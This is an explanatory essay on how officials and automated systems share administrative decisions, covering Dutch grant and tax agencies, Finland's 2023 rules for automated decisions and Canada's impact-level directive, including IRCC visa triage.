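# Hybrid human-machine bureaucracies: how officials and automated systems can share control of public decisions during a long transition

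## What a bureaucracy does, and the ways to divide its work between people and machines

A bureaucracy is an organisation of offices with fixed duties, a chain of command, written records and general rules. Examples include tax authorities, benefit agencies and licensing offices. They mainly produce administrative decisions, in which a public body settles a person's rights, duties or benefits, such as a tax assessment, a student grant or a speeding fine. In a hybrid human-machine bureaucracy, officials and automated systems share the work of making these decisions. This arrangement is older than the current interest in artificial intelligence (AI). *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces one example to the mid-1960s, when the Dutch office for student grants installed its first computers. From 1986, a computer there calculated and printed decisions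 that no official had assessed.

### Why offices exist

The standard account of bureaucracy comes from the German sociologist Max Weber, in *Bureaucracy*, published after he died in 1920. In his account, rules lay down what each office does and what means of compulsion it may use. Higher offices supervise lower ones, and a citizen can appeal upwards by a regular route. Officials have expert training, work from written files that the office keeps, and follow general rules that a newcomer can learn. An office with authority over a matter should regulate it in general terms rather than issue a separate command for each case, as a prince does when granting favours.

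Weber's list describes an "ideal type", which *Weberian Bureaucracy* (Sager and Rosser, 2021) explains as a deliberately one-sided model against which researchers can measure actual organisations. Weber did not think any real office worked quite like this, though later writers often mistook the model for a description or for advice. It is still useful for comparison because much of the list (fixed inputs, general rules, a stored record) could pass for the specification of a computer program. Mökander and Schroeder (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, treat government AI as the latest step in a long shift from custom and personal rule to calculation. They warn that when people complain that an automated agency is cold and impersonal, the cause may be that the system works too well, which better engineering will not fix.

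Weber's officials have careers and salaries, and a superior can discipline them, a part of his model that fits software badly. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that accountability in an agency depends on people who respond to reward and penalty. They would therefore treat AI as part of the office's machinery and have every line of responsibility run through human beings up to elected politicians.

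The American social scientist Herbert Simon tried to explain why anyone needs so many of the offices Weber describes. In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) recalled a puzzle from Milwaukee in the 1930s, where the school board and the public works department ran the playgrounds together. Their heads seemed to agree on the aims but quarrelled constantly over how much to spend on maintenance and how much on supervising play. According to economics textbooks, they should have compared what an extra dollar would achieve in each use. They couldn't, because nobody could measure it, and because one man saw a playground as a green space in a grey city while the other saw a place for children to play with adult help.

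Simon argued that people cannot know all their options or work out all the consequences, so they settle for choices that are good enough, swap large goals for smaller ones they can measure, and divide a decision among specialists. He concluded that large organisations are "machinery for coping with the limits of man's abilities to comprehend and compute". *Herbert A. Simon* (Simonsen, 1994) quotes a 1973 article in which Simon called attention "the chief bottleneck in organizational activity" and proposed a test for any new component, human or machine: it should put out much less information than it takes in. A system that attaches a long report to every file would fail this test.

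If offices exist largely because people can attend to little and remember little, a machine with far more capacity removes some of the reason for dividing work as agencies now do. Agencies would still need appeals and someone who answers for mistakes. They would also still lose facts that their forms have no box for, as paper offices already did. A paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that bureaucracies and machines both process information by reducing reality to narrow inputs, such as the entries on a form.

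### One grant claim in three kinds of office

Bovens and Zouridis, two Dutch scholars of public administration, divide the history of large decision-making agencies into three stages. To compare them, suppose the same student applies for a grant at each stage. Her father is a shopkeeper who keeps poor accounts.

In the *street-level bureaucracy* of the early 1960s, one official handles an application for student aid from start to finish. The term comes from the political scientist Michael Lipsky, who studied public employees who deal directly with citizens and have wide discretion, meaning the legal freedom to choose between outcomes after weighing the particular case. The official estimates the father's income and may telephone the student or ask her dean about her progress. He may award her less than a male student on the ground that she can sew her own clothes. One head of department saw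 a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for a degree. The main control is that the official's superior signs the decision.

In the *screen-level bureaucracy*, the computer largely determines what officials decide. At first the computer only stored details and printed letters. But automating one step forces an agency to standardise the steps before it. A printed template needs fixed categories, which need a standard assessment, which in turn needs standard facts. By the early 1980s officials could do little except accept or reject the computer's proposal, and in practice they pressed a button to accept. The Student Finance Act of 1986 then set out the assessment in great detail. Clerks typed in the forms and the computer did everything else. Our applicant could reach a person with the power to assess her case only by lodging a formal objection.

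In the *system-level bureaucracy*, which the grants agency began to build around 1996, the clerks disappear too. The student enters her own details, and the father's income can come straight from the tax authority. The remaining staff design and maintain the software, manage the process, run the help desk or deal with objections. Discretion moves to the software's designers, who must decide what a vague phrase in the law means before a program can apply it. Their interpretations can be legally wrong. The administrative court rejected the reading of the travel expense rules that the agency had built into its software.

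Bovens and Zouridis based the scheme on two Dutch examples, student grants and traffic fines, and limited it to agencies that handle thousands of routine legal decisions. They left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would develop the same way. Their summary of the final stage overstated the change by listing human involvement in individual cases as "none". *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) later reported that computers decided 77% of Dutch child-benefit applications in 2014 and about 90% of the 11 million tax returns filed each year. Officials decided the rest, mostly cases with a possible fraud risk or a foreign element. The mature system-level agency therefore turned out to be a hybrid, in which software also selects the cases that people see.

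In a survey of 549 Dutch inspectors, de Boer and Raaphorst (2023), in *Automation and discretion*, found that automation reduced the discretion inspectors felt they had and changed how they enforced the rules, but that the first effect did not explain the second. *Digital discretion*, a literature review, concludes that digital tools can strengthen ethical and democratic values in this kind of work while weakening professional and relational ones. That seems to fit the case of the shopkeeper's daughter, since no official cuts her grant for being able to sew, but none rings her dean either.

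### The eight functions

Handling a claim like hers involves at least eight functions, and each can be assigned to a different person or machine. Asking whether the person or the machine decides is therefore too coarse.

1. **Setting rules:** parliament and the ministry lay down who qualifies and for how much.
2. **Gathering facts:** a conversation, a form or another agency's database supplies the student's details and her father's income.
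3. **Applying fixed rules:** the facts go into a formula and an amount comes out.
4. **Using discretion:** someone weighs what the formula cannot settle, such as a shop with no proper accounts.
5. **Hearing people and giving reasons:** the student puts her side and learns why she got that amount.
6. **Reviewing single decisions:** a superior, an objections officer or a court looks at her grant again.
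7. **Supervising the whole system:** someone examines grants in bulk for faults that no single file would show.
8. **Answering for the result:** a minister or agency head explains failures in public and bears the consequences.

In the early 1960s, one official and his superior performed most of functions two to six. Automation divided these functions. Software completely took over applying the fixed rules, while the students themselves and other agencies took over gathering facts. Designers gained a share in the first function, setting the rules, and AI could take on more of it. Mökander and Schroeder distinguish automating casework from optimising policy, in which a system might test many possible tax schedules against a goal that politicians have chosen.

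An agency can lose discretion without any machine gaining it. Before 1990 a Dutch prosecutor could reduce a speeding fine if the driver showed that a traffic sign had been missing. A new law then moved these offences from criminal to administrative law, with fixed fines that a computer could issue from camera data. The legislature had removed the discretion to consider missing signs, so the computer did not need to exercise it. How easily a function can be automated depends a good deal on how the law is drafted, since if-then rules are easier to translate into code than a list of interests to balance.

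Function eight hardly changed. Zouridis and colleagues note that ministers and senior managers still formally approve every new application and every link between databases. But they also found that the decision rules in the child-benefit and tax systems were "virtually untraceable", even for the agencies' own IT experts, so a minister can be fully responsible for a rule that the agency itself can barely trace.

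### Where to put the person

Agencies have four basic ways to combine an official with an automated system, and many use more than one.

With *decision support*, the system gives a score, a draft or a recommendation, and an official decides. The official is free to reach a conclusion the system didn't suggest.

With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. This can be a weaker safeguard than it sounds, since the Dutch grant officers of the early 1980s had this role and simply approved the system's output. Much depends on whether the official can override the system, replacing its output with a different decision, and whether she has the time and information to do so. Bovens and Zouridis cite research on expert systems (programs that apply coded legal rules) which found that the legal quality of decisions improved greatly when the program covered the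 whole problem. Most errors arose where it covered only part of the problem and officials relied on it too heavily, an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. On that evidence, they wondered whether the screen-level office might be the worst of their three stages from a constitutional point of view.

Dutch tax returns illustrate Simon's bottleneck. If officials spent five minutes on each of 11 million returns, they would need about 917,000 hours, or some 570 people working 1,600 hours a year. A national tax authority could employ that many people, but five minutes is hardly enough to check a return. Spending half an hour on each would take more than 3,400 people.

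With a *human on the loop*, a person monitors the running system and steps in when something looks wrong, but nobody approves individual decisions. This arrangement suits AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step direction, because there may be no single moment at which to approve their work. The monitor can catch only the problems that show up in the information they see. In the system-level agencies that Zouridis and colleagues describe, managers checked output only in quantitative terms, and such checks would miss a wrong rule that ran on time.

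The last arrangement is the *automated decision with later appeal*. An automated decision is an administrative decision issued without an official examining that case, and a person looks at it only if the citizen objects. Dutch grants worked this way after 1986 and traffic fines after 1990. The arrangement is cheap to run and reserves officials' time for people who ask for it. But citizens must notice errors themselves and know where to complain, and the agency that collected the fines at first left its telephone number off the penalty notice. Few drivers appealed, perhaps because the fines were correct or because a small fine was not worth the trouble. We cannot tell which from the number of appeals.

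### Checking a decision and supervising a system

All four arrangements can fail when people confuse checking a decision with supervising a system. Checking means asking whether a particular student received the right grant, while supervising means asking whether the rules, data and software produce the right grants in general. Officials can check individual files well and still leave the system unsupervised. If an objections officer spots the faulty travel-expenses rule but corrects only one student's grant, everyone who did not object still has the wrong amount, and the program will keep repeating the error. Supervision doesn't replace checking either, because a system that is very accurate on average can still be badly wrong about one shopkeeper's daughter.

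To protect individuals, Bovens and Zouridis suggested hardship clauses, which let an official depart from a rule when it produces a plainly unjust result, and a charter guaranteeing that a member of staff will assess a person's situation on request. For the system as a whole, they suggested a review of new rules before programmers turn them into code, publication of the decision trees, and regular inspection by the national audit office or a new authority. They had no trial of these remedies to report. Separating the two kinds of remedy still seems right, because the audit office cannot hear every student's case and objections officers cannot find faults in cases that never reach them.

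### Why the mixture will last

The Dutch record suggests that agencies can't move quickly from one form to the other, or at least that they haven't. The grants office took about thirty years to get from its first computers to the beginnings of a system-level agency, and most of the causes of delay remain.

Law is one of them. The grants office had used computers for twenty years before the Act recognised the work they did. Traffic enforcement is a partial counterexample, since the 1990 reform changed the whole chain at once, but even there the offices had used computers since the late 1970s. A legislature can move fast once it acts, but until then agencies must keep providing the officials, hearings and objection procedures that existing law requires.

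Old software is another problem. The child-benefit and tax systems had been added to over many years, but only their appearance had been modernised. In some of them, staff could not properly undo a decision. They could note that a recorded code was wrong, but they could not delete the code. After several expensive failures, a Dutch parliamentary enquiry found that large systems take a long time to build and that policy tends to change in the meantime. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) reports significant productivity gains for programmers who use AI, so rebuilding may now go faster, but someone still has to establish what the old rules were and whether they were lawful.

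Machines are also better at some functions than at others, and what they can do keeps changing. In 2015 and 2016, Dutch officials handled cases of children born abroad because the data were not available digitally, or because coding the law for such cases cost too much. Current AI could probably handle many of those cases, but functions will not all shift to machines at the same speed. Fact-gathering depends mainly on what a machine can do, whereas answering for the result depends on whom parliament and the public will accept in that role, however accurate machines become.

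Bullock and colleagues point to a shortage of people who can put AI systems into working organisations. They also describe a tax department whose fraud-detection model performed well. Inspectors confirmed that the fraudulent firms it flagged did not exist, but the department acted late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for dealing with the flags. Losing existing staff can do as much harm as lacking people who can introduce AI. Schmitz and Bryson want agencies to keep enough employees to absorb crises and turnover without losing institutional knowledge, and they want those who work with AI to be able to check that it is working correctly. The Dutch grants agency kept a few experienced officials to hear objections after 1986. Once such people retire, an agency that no longer trains anyone on ordinary cases may struggle to replace them.

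Most agencies will therefore combine officials and automated systems for years to come, and people will use the phrase "human oversight" for very different combinations. For each case that follows, we should ask which person or machine held each of the eight functions, and whether they were able to carry it out.

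## Finland's law: machines apply fixed rules, officials decide everything else

Since 1 May 2023, Finnish law has allowed an agency to automate an administrative decision only if no part of the case needs individual assessment, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. Of the eight functions, software may take over applying fixed rules, while officials continue to exercise discretion.

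Finland, like the Netherlands, automated decisions years before it passed a general law on them. The law came about mainly because of a worry about the eighth function, answering for the result. Finland's constitution makes each civil servant personally responsible for the lawfulness of their official acts, which is hard to apply when no civil servant made the decision. *ADM in Public Administration in Finland and Hungary* (Mäntylä, Barta and Karjalainen, 2025) describes how the immigration service proposed to make one manager liable for whatever its software decided. Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee, which checks bills against the constitution, called this formal and artificial. The Parliamentary Ombudsman, who oversees the legality of what authorities do, objected to a similar arrangement at the tax administration. Both the committee and the Ombudsman wanted general legislation.

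Parliament responded by adding a chapter to each of two laws. Chapter 8b of the Administrative Procedure Act specifies which decisions an agency may automate. Chapter 6a of the Act on Information Management in Public Administration sets out what the agency must do before and after it switches a system on.

### The test

Finnish law allows a matter to be automated if no part of it requires "case-specific consideration", or if an official has already considered the parts that do (English text at Finlex, 2003, the state's legal database). The software must follow processing rules, which the information management act defines as rules that a natural person has drawn up in advance. This definition excludes systems that learn their own rules from data, although it doesn't mention AI.

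Agencies give "case-specific consideration" a fairly narrow meaning. KEHA Centre's *Automated decision-making* (2024), which covers statements on whether jobseekers qualify for unemployment benefit, takes its definition from the government's explanatory memorandum. A case needs no individual assessment if the answer follows clearly from the law and the facts, or if the law leaves plenty of room for interpretation but the agency has a settled practice of deciding that type of case in the same way. The second condition allows agencies to automate many decisions that once depended on officials' discretion.

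### What an agency must do

*Lag om ändring av lagen om informationshantering inom den offentliga förvaltningen* (Finlands författningssamling, 2023), the official Swedish text of the amending act, requires an agency first to record who is responsible for each duty and to describe the processing rules clearly enough to show that they are lawful. The description must cover how the agency avoids discrimination, establishes the facts, hears the person and gives reasons. Someone must check this material for lawfulness and approve it. For at least five years after each decision, the agency must be able to show which rules produced it and at which stages a person took part. The Dutch agencies whose own experts could barely trace their decision rules would have struggled to meet this requirement.

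The agency then tests the system against the documents, and retests it whenever it changes the procedure. Next it must issue a *deployment decision*, a formal document that lists the legal grounds, the supporting papers, the start date, the person who decided and a contact for questions, and publish it on its website. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor the quality of the decisions and keep the underlying data accurate. If it finds an error that could affect an outcome, it must act without delay and record the error and its consequences.

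It must also name a person responsible for testing and a person responsible for monitoring and errors. Public employees who are not civil servants carry the same criminal liability as civil servants for these tasks, except for the penalty of removal from office. According to Mäntylä and colleagues, the drafters included this because many people who develop and maintain the systems are not civil servants. This ties liability to specific jobs in building and monitoring the system, which is more convincing than blaming one manager for millions of decisions. Fault is still harder to assign when several careful people approved a bad rule than when one person skipped a test.

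In each automated decision, the agency must state that software made it and where to find the deployment decision. A natural person must be able to ask the agency, free of charge, to correct the automated decision in all respects, and a machine generally may not handle that request. The agency need not offer this route if it simply granted a claim that affects nobody else.

A jobseeker cannot formally appeal against an automated employment statement. She can ask the employment authority to reconsider it, or wait until the benefit payer bases a decision on it, then appeal that decision, first to an appeals board and then to the Insurance Court. This process can be long, and someone who has just lost an income may find it a weak safeguard.

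For systems that were already running, agencies had 18 months, until 31 October 2024, to approve the documentation and make a deployment decision, or stop using the system. The Finnish Patent and Registration Office (PRH), which keeps the company register, had accepted changes of contact details automatically since November 2009, and approved the practice in its *Päätös automaattisen ratkaisumenettelyn käyttöönotosta* (2024). The transport agency Traficom (2024) approved on the final day its automated procedure for driving theory tests, which had been in use since January 2016. The deadline forced agencies to write down how long-standing systems worked, but each agency approved its own systems.

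### A parcel at Customs

Finnish Customs issued about 13.7 million decisions in 2024. Software made roughly 98% of them, and officials made the remaining 300,000 or so. Customs has published separate deployment decisions for imports, exports, transit and other procedures.

Suppose a woman in Tampere orders a coat from outside the EU. When she starts the import declaration, Customs tells her that software may decide the matter. The system processes every normal declaration automatically unless there is a reason to send it to a person. If it accepts hers, it issues the decisions that clear and release the coat. Customs describes this as deciding in line with the customer's claim, though she may still get a tax bill. If the declaration is not acceptable, an official hears her and decides.

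There are exceptions. If she asks to cancel the declaration before clearance, software can grant or refuse the request. It can also cancel the declaration if she misses a time limit. For some later corrections, which use the second branch of the legal test, an official assesses the case and sends her a proposed decision. The system confirms it if she accepts or does not reply by the deadline. Since January 2024, a special provision in the Customs Act has also allowed software to grant certain requests for review, but only an official can refuse one.

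To check quality, Customs pulls some suitable cases out for manual processing, partly by risk criteria and partly at random. Risk criteria pick out declarations that already look suspicious, while random checks can reveal a fault that nobody suspected. Customs' public description does not give the numbers needed to judge how well the random checks do this. If a faulty rule made one in every 10,000 automated decisions wrong, it would produce about 1,340 wrong decisions a year. A random sample of 1,000 would have less than a 10% chance of including one. To have a 95% chance, Customs would need to sample about 30,000, and the official would still have to notice the error.

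Customs has chosen not to automate sanctions against customers, a restriction the general law doesn't require. PRH's *Päätös automaattisen ratkaisumenettelyn käyttöönotosta* (2025) introduced an automatic fee for companies that fail to file a required notification after a reminder. Under a 2024 decision with the same title, PRH also used an automated procedure to order the removal of companies from the register. Even a serious step such as striking off a company can be automated if the conditions are fixed, but matters that call for judgment cannot, however trivial they are. Canada's directive instead sorts decisions by their stakes.

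Other agencies automate only decisions in the applicant's favour. The Finnish Forest Centre uses software for forestry grants only to approve applications or to pay grants as reported (Suomen metsäkeskus, 2025). Valtiokonttori's *Automaattisen ratkaisumenettelyn käyttöönotto valtion vastuuseen perustuvissa vahingonkorvauksissa* (2026) describes a similar limit for compensation claims against the state. Valtiokonttori, the State Treasury, decides about 1,600 such claims a year, and some 700 concern losses that public guardians have caused to the people whose affairs they manage. Since 15 June 2026, software has been able to pay simple guardianship claims, such as those for collection charges on a bill the guardian forgot, but only if the guardian files the claim, acting under official liability. An official handles any claim filed by the person under guardianship.

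This protects people from being refused by a machine, but hardly anyone objects to receiving too much money. In a system that can only approve claims, wrong payments will come to light mainly through the agency's own checks, so sampling matters more here than appeals.

### Article 22 and the Swedish alternative

The 2023 law also had to satisfy Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards. The Finnish government noted in *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle laiksi digitaalisten palvelujen tarjoamisesta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (Suomen hallitus, 2026), a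 bill on automated advice, that public authorities cannot normally rely on contract or consent. They therefore need a law that authorises such decisions, and chapter 8b is the general one.

Chapter 8b applies when an agency formally concludes a case, but Article 22 can apply earlier. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score calculated by the German company SCHUFA was itself an automated decision. Banks made the lending decisions, but a poor score led them to refuse in almost every case. Finland's deputy data protection ombudsman has reasoned similarly about tools that search patient records for people who may need care. A professional would examine the people the tool selected, but for everyone else, not being selected was probably the decision.

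Sweden's provision on automated decisions is much shorter than Finland's. One line of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since July 2018, allows a decision to be made by one official, by several together, or automatically. It sets no test for which matters are suitable for automation and imposes no duty to publish anything. Any further protection comes from the rest of Swedish administrative law. Germany's approach is between the two. Like Finland, it allows full automation where there is no discretion, but Mäntylä and colleagues read its law as letting the system learn from data.

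The Swedish approach spares agencies paperwork and won't go out of date when the technology changes. Finland's gives outsiders documentation to read and a named official to ask. We can't tell from the statutes alone which country's citizens get more correct decisions.

### Can anyone separate discretion from rules?

The Finnish test is easy to apply when a decision needs no judgment, such as charging a fixed fee, or a great deal of it, such as deciding whether a child is safe at home. It is harder to apply in its second category, where the law leaves room for judgment but officials follow a settled practice.

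Suppose a statute covers "reasonable" travel costs, and officials have for years approved every claim under 50 euros. The agency may now code the 50-euro limit as a processing rule, which means it uses its discretion once, in advance, for all claimants. That may well be fairer than letting the outcome depend on which official handles the claim, and the law's drafters argued that rule-based automation can promote equality because it treats like cases alike. But practice also stops developing, because once software settles all the ordinary claims, officials no longer see them and may not notice that fares have doubled.

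Finnish researchers cited by Mäntylä and colleagues add that it can be hard to tell whether a phrase in a statute allows discretion. As with the Dutch grants software, the people who write the rules make choices that can hide that discretion. The Finnish law can't eliminate these choices, but it makes them easier to find because somebody must write the rules down and sign them.

The best defence is probably to make it easy for cases to move from the automated track to an official. KEHA Centre sends a case to an official if the jobseeker volunteers a statement when offered a hearing. It also sends some cases where her account conflicts with other information. This helps people who know their situation is unusual and say so, but it helps less when someone simply picks the closest option on the form.

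The agency decides whether a type of case needs individual assessment. Its decision to deploy an automated system counts as an internal order, and nobody can appeal against it. But a citizen can challenge the result in her own case, and the Chancellor of Justice, who supervises the legality of government, has special responsibility for the general principles of automated systems. A 2024 report for the Nordic Council of Ministers found that ombudsmen lead the control of digital administration across the region and that courts are largely absent from it. It rated Finland as well advanced in dealing with liability.

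The agencies' point of view also shaped the law itself. University of Helsinki researchers read all the statements submitted while officials were drafting it. The university's *Digital administration turns citizens into quality controllers* describes the views of citizens as "conspicuously absent". Much of what the public can learn about the systems still comes from the agencies that run them. Deployment decisions provide a useful record that testing and monitoring plans exist, but they don't show how often the software is wrong.

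### Does the ban on learning systems hold?

Agencies seem to be following the law's rule on who may issue the final decision. Traficom, Customs, KEHA Centre and Valtiokonttori each state that they do not use learning AI in automated decisions. The Ministry of Justice reports in *Tekoälyn hyödyntäminen hallintomenettelyssä* (Oikeusministeriö, 2025) that in practice people interpret the current law as barring any more or less autonomous AI system from deciding a case.

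The ban does not cover decisions that a system drafts and an official checks and finalises. PRH explains on its website that these are not automated decisions under the Act, and Mäntylä and colleagues note that machine learning remains possible in supporting tasks. An agency could therefore have AI draft every decision and an official approve each one. Chapters 8b and 6a would not apply, so the agency would need no deployment decision under them. This arrangement would be close to the Dutch screen-level office, where grant officers pressed a button to accept. Finland's heaviest safeguards therefore apply to simple, traceable software, while lighter ones apply to AI drafting with official approval, which may be harder to control.

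Article 22 might close part of this gap. If officials accept the AI's draft in nearly every case, a court could apply the reasoning in the credit-score ruling and treat the draft as the real decision. Chapter 8b could not then authorise that decision, because no person wrote the rules behind it. But someone would first have to show how rarely the officials disagreed with the AI, and a jobseeker is unlikely to fund such a case. An agency that wanted to comply could start by recording how often its officials override the drafts.

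Finland bans learning systems mostly because an agency must be able to show which rule decided a case and which official answers for that rule. Better AI would eventually answer the objection that such systems make too many mistakes, but greater accuracy would not meet this requirement unless the model also worked from rules that people can inspect. It is unclear whether a natural person has "drawn up" the processing rules, as the definition requires, if AI drafts them and an official reads and approves them. The definition could soon matter more than the ban itself, though it dates from a time when this question hardly arose.

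Reform has begun with automated advice. Since 2023, agencies have been allowed to use chatbots only if they can verify the content in advance, which rules out many AI systems. The government's 2026 bill, planned to take effect on 1 January 2027 or soon after, would lift that restriction. Agencies would have to ensure that the advice is lawful, monitor it and keep human advice available. In the 75 responses to the draft, several respondents, including the Chancellor of Justice, criticised some of the new duties as too general. Valtiokonttori warned of more compensation claims. Someone advised that she does not qualify may never apply, as the government acknowledges in the bill, and would then have no decision to appeal against.

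Finland's government has promised in its programme to make automatic official decisions with AI possible. The Ministry of Justice began studying the legal conditions in December 2025 and is due to publish an interim report by the end of 2026. It will assess whether to start drafting legislation only after the study ends in late 2027. An earlier government project found that agencies were not yet raising many concrete needs for AI in decision-making, which may explain the slow pace. Estonia's justice ministry, by contrast, circulated a draft law in December 2025 that would give automated procedures a legal basis whatever technology they use.

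## Canada's directive: more human involvement as the stakes rise

Canada's federal government requires more human involvement when a decision could do more harm. A Finnish agency asks whether a case needs judgment, whereas a Canadian department answers a questionnaire about its system, and the score places the system on one of four impact levels. Software may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

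These rules are in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which binds most federal institutions. The Treasury Board is a committee of ministers, so it can revise the directive without going to Parliament. It did so in 2021, 2023 and 2025, according to the timeline in the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The current version dates from 24 June 2025 and puts more weight on senior managers' accountability and on testing and monitoring. *SCITUS* (2026), a paper that adapts an American risk framework to Canadian rules, gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for existing systems to comply.

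The directive covers any technology that "either assists or replaces" the judgment of a human decision-maker, so a Canadian department must assess a system even if the software only drafts decisions and an official approves each one. Finland's heaviest safeguards do not apply to such a system.

### From answers to a level

The questionnaire, called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department has done to reduce it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the scoring. Answers about risk can add up to 169 points: 55 for the data, 52 for the impact of the decision, 22 for the project, 17 for the system, 15 for the algorithm and 8 for the type of decision. Answers about precautions, such as consultations and audit trails, can add up to 77. If a department earns at least 80% of those points, its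 risk score falls by 15%. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level.

One Canadian employment insurance tool identifies claims where a recalculation would change nothing. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for the tool give it a risk score of 30 and a precaution score of 29. It earned no deduction from the risk score and was rated Level I. On today's scale, 30 points would be about 18% of the maximum.

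| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Expected impact | Little or none, brief | Moderate, probably reversible | High, hard to reverse | Very high, irreversible |
| Final decision | Software may make it | Software may make it | A person | A person |
| Outside experts | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
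| Public notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a description of the system | Notice and a description of the system |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Special approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

The table follows the April 2023 text, and official guidance from May 2026 still ties peer review and human involvement to the level. At every level, a department must test its data and model for bias before launch, and afterwards it must monitor the results and tell people how to challenge a decision. At Level I, it only has to publish a general explanation of common results, but at higher levels it must explain a refusal to the person it refused.

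At Levels III and IV, the 2023 text also requires "specific human intervention points" before the final decision. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal paper, still cites this rule as the Canadian position. The rule applies to approvals as well as refusals, but it doesn't specify what the person must read or how long they should take.

Oddly, a severe impact alone does not trigger the requirement for a human decision. A system that gets the maximum score for the impact and type of its decisions, and nothing for anything else, has 60 points out of 169, or 36%, which is Level II. A real system that could ruin someone's life would probably also get points for using personal data.

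The deduction can also change a system's level. A risk score of 95 is 56% of the maximum, which puts a system at Level III. If the department has taken enough precautions, the score drops to about 81, or 48%, and the system moves to Level II, where a human no longer has to make the final decision. Some precautions make errors less likely, but an audit trail or a round of consultations does little to make a wrong decision easier to reverse, and reversibility is part of what the levels are supposed to measure.

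### Sorting visitor visas

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) has used software to sort visitor visa applications since 2018, beginning with those from China and India. In January 2022, after the software had sorted more than a million applications, the department extended it to all visitor visa applications from outside Canada (IRCC, 2022). The department reported that the software made assessing routine files 87% faster, but this figure doesn't measure accuracy. The department placed the system at Level II.

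Suppose two people apply to visit relatives in Toronto. The first received a Canadian visa six years ago and the second has never had one. Each application has two main parts: eligibility, which includes whether the applicant will leave at the end of the stay, and admissibility, which covers security and criminal checks.

The software first applies rules that officers have written. It then applies rules from a decision tree, a model that splits past applications by one characteristic after another until each group has reliably similar outcomes. *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, an account by the law firm Meurrens Law based partly on released government records, describes how the early system for China sorted applications into three tiers. Only the lowest-risk tier qualified for automatic approval of eligibility.

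The first applicant may well count as routine, because the department gives approval for a visit in the past ten years as an example of a routine case. If so, software approves her eligibility, and an officer checks her admissibility, makes the final decision and can overturn the software's finding. The second applicant is more likely to go to an officer for a full review, which need not lead to a refusal. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* describes a similar tool for visitor record applications, and the department expects officers to approve most of the files that tool passes to them.

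*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines the published assessment, in which IRCC states that officers do not learn the sorting rules or receive the system's analysis. An officer who gets a file only for admissibility checks can presumably tell that its eligibility has been approved, but not why. Officers may also use Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that shows details from many applications on one screen and can generate notes for refusals. When they open it, a message reminds them that it does not replace reading the documents.

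The system is at Level II, so the directive would allow IRCC to approve these visas without an officer. The officer's final decision is a safeguard beyond what the directive requires. By contrast, under IRCC's emergency travel scheme for Ukrainians, software alone decides to approve some applications.

### A system that never refuses

IRCC's tools may approve all or part of an application, but they may not refuse one or recommend refusal. As with Finland's forestry grants, this protects people from the mistake they would most resent, a wrongful refusal by a machine. It also makes the system easier to defend, because an officer makes every refusal.

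Automating only favourable decisions can still put some people at a disadvantage. In a hypothetical example, two groups each have 100 equally deserving applicants, and officers wrongly refuse 5% of the files they review in full. If software approves the eligibility of 80 people in the first group and 40 in the second, officers will wrongly refuse one person in the first group and three in the second. This can happen even if officers are not prejudiced and the software never refuses anyone, because more of the second group's files are exposed to human error.

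Previous travel could produce such a difference, because people whom Canada used to turn away have fewer past visas to show. The model may also learn from unfair decisions, a concern that Bellissimo Law Group, an immigration firm, raised in a brief to Parliament. IRCC replies that lawyers, policy experts, officers and data analysts review every rule, and that it checks whether the tools' results match those of full human reviews. This comparison would catch software that departs from officers' practice, but not a bias that the officers share.

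Nationality also matters directly, since IRCC's *Question Period Note* describes separate models for China, India and all other countries. There may be good statistical reasons for this, but the department keeps the rules secret to prevent fraud, so outsiders cannot check whether the models treat similar applicants alike.

### What gets assessed

IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists nine tools that automate at least part of a decision. Eight have completed assessments. The ninth handles electronic travel authorisations for visitors who do not need a visa, and it can make the entire approval decision. IRCC built it before assessments became compulsory, and under the government's guidance an older system needs a new assessment only if the department changes it significantly.

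The directive also excludes systems still in testing and bodies that report to Parliament, such as the Auditor General. The 2021 version excluded national security systems too. IRCC does not have to assess tools that only assign files to officers, and it has not assessed the tool that sorts study permit applications. That exemption looks debatable, because the 2023 text covers any "related assessment about a client" and the tool sorts applicants by how complex their cases are. IRCC regards Chinook as a spreadsheet, not AI, but lists an assessment of it as in progress.

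Compliance across the whole government is harder to judge. In November 2025 the government published a register of its AI systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) counted 409 systems in the register, across 42 organisations, with 86% of them for internal use. Many of these, such as translation tools, need no assessment, so dividing the number of assessments by 409 would not give a compliance rate. The register also rarely described how staff learn to interpret a system's output or recognise its failures. The government calls the register an early version and has asked for suggestions.

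Official reviews have led to changes in the directive. In *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies listed scope, peer review and the timing of publication among its problems. The 2023 amendments then required departments to publish assessments and peer review findings before launching a system.

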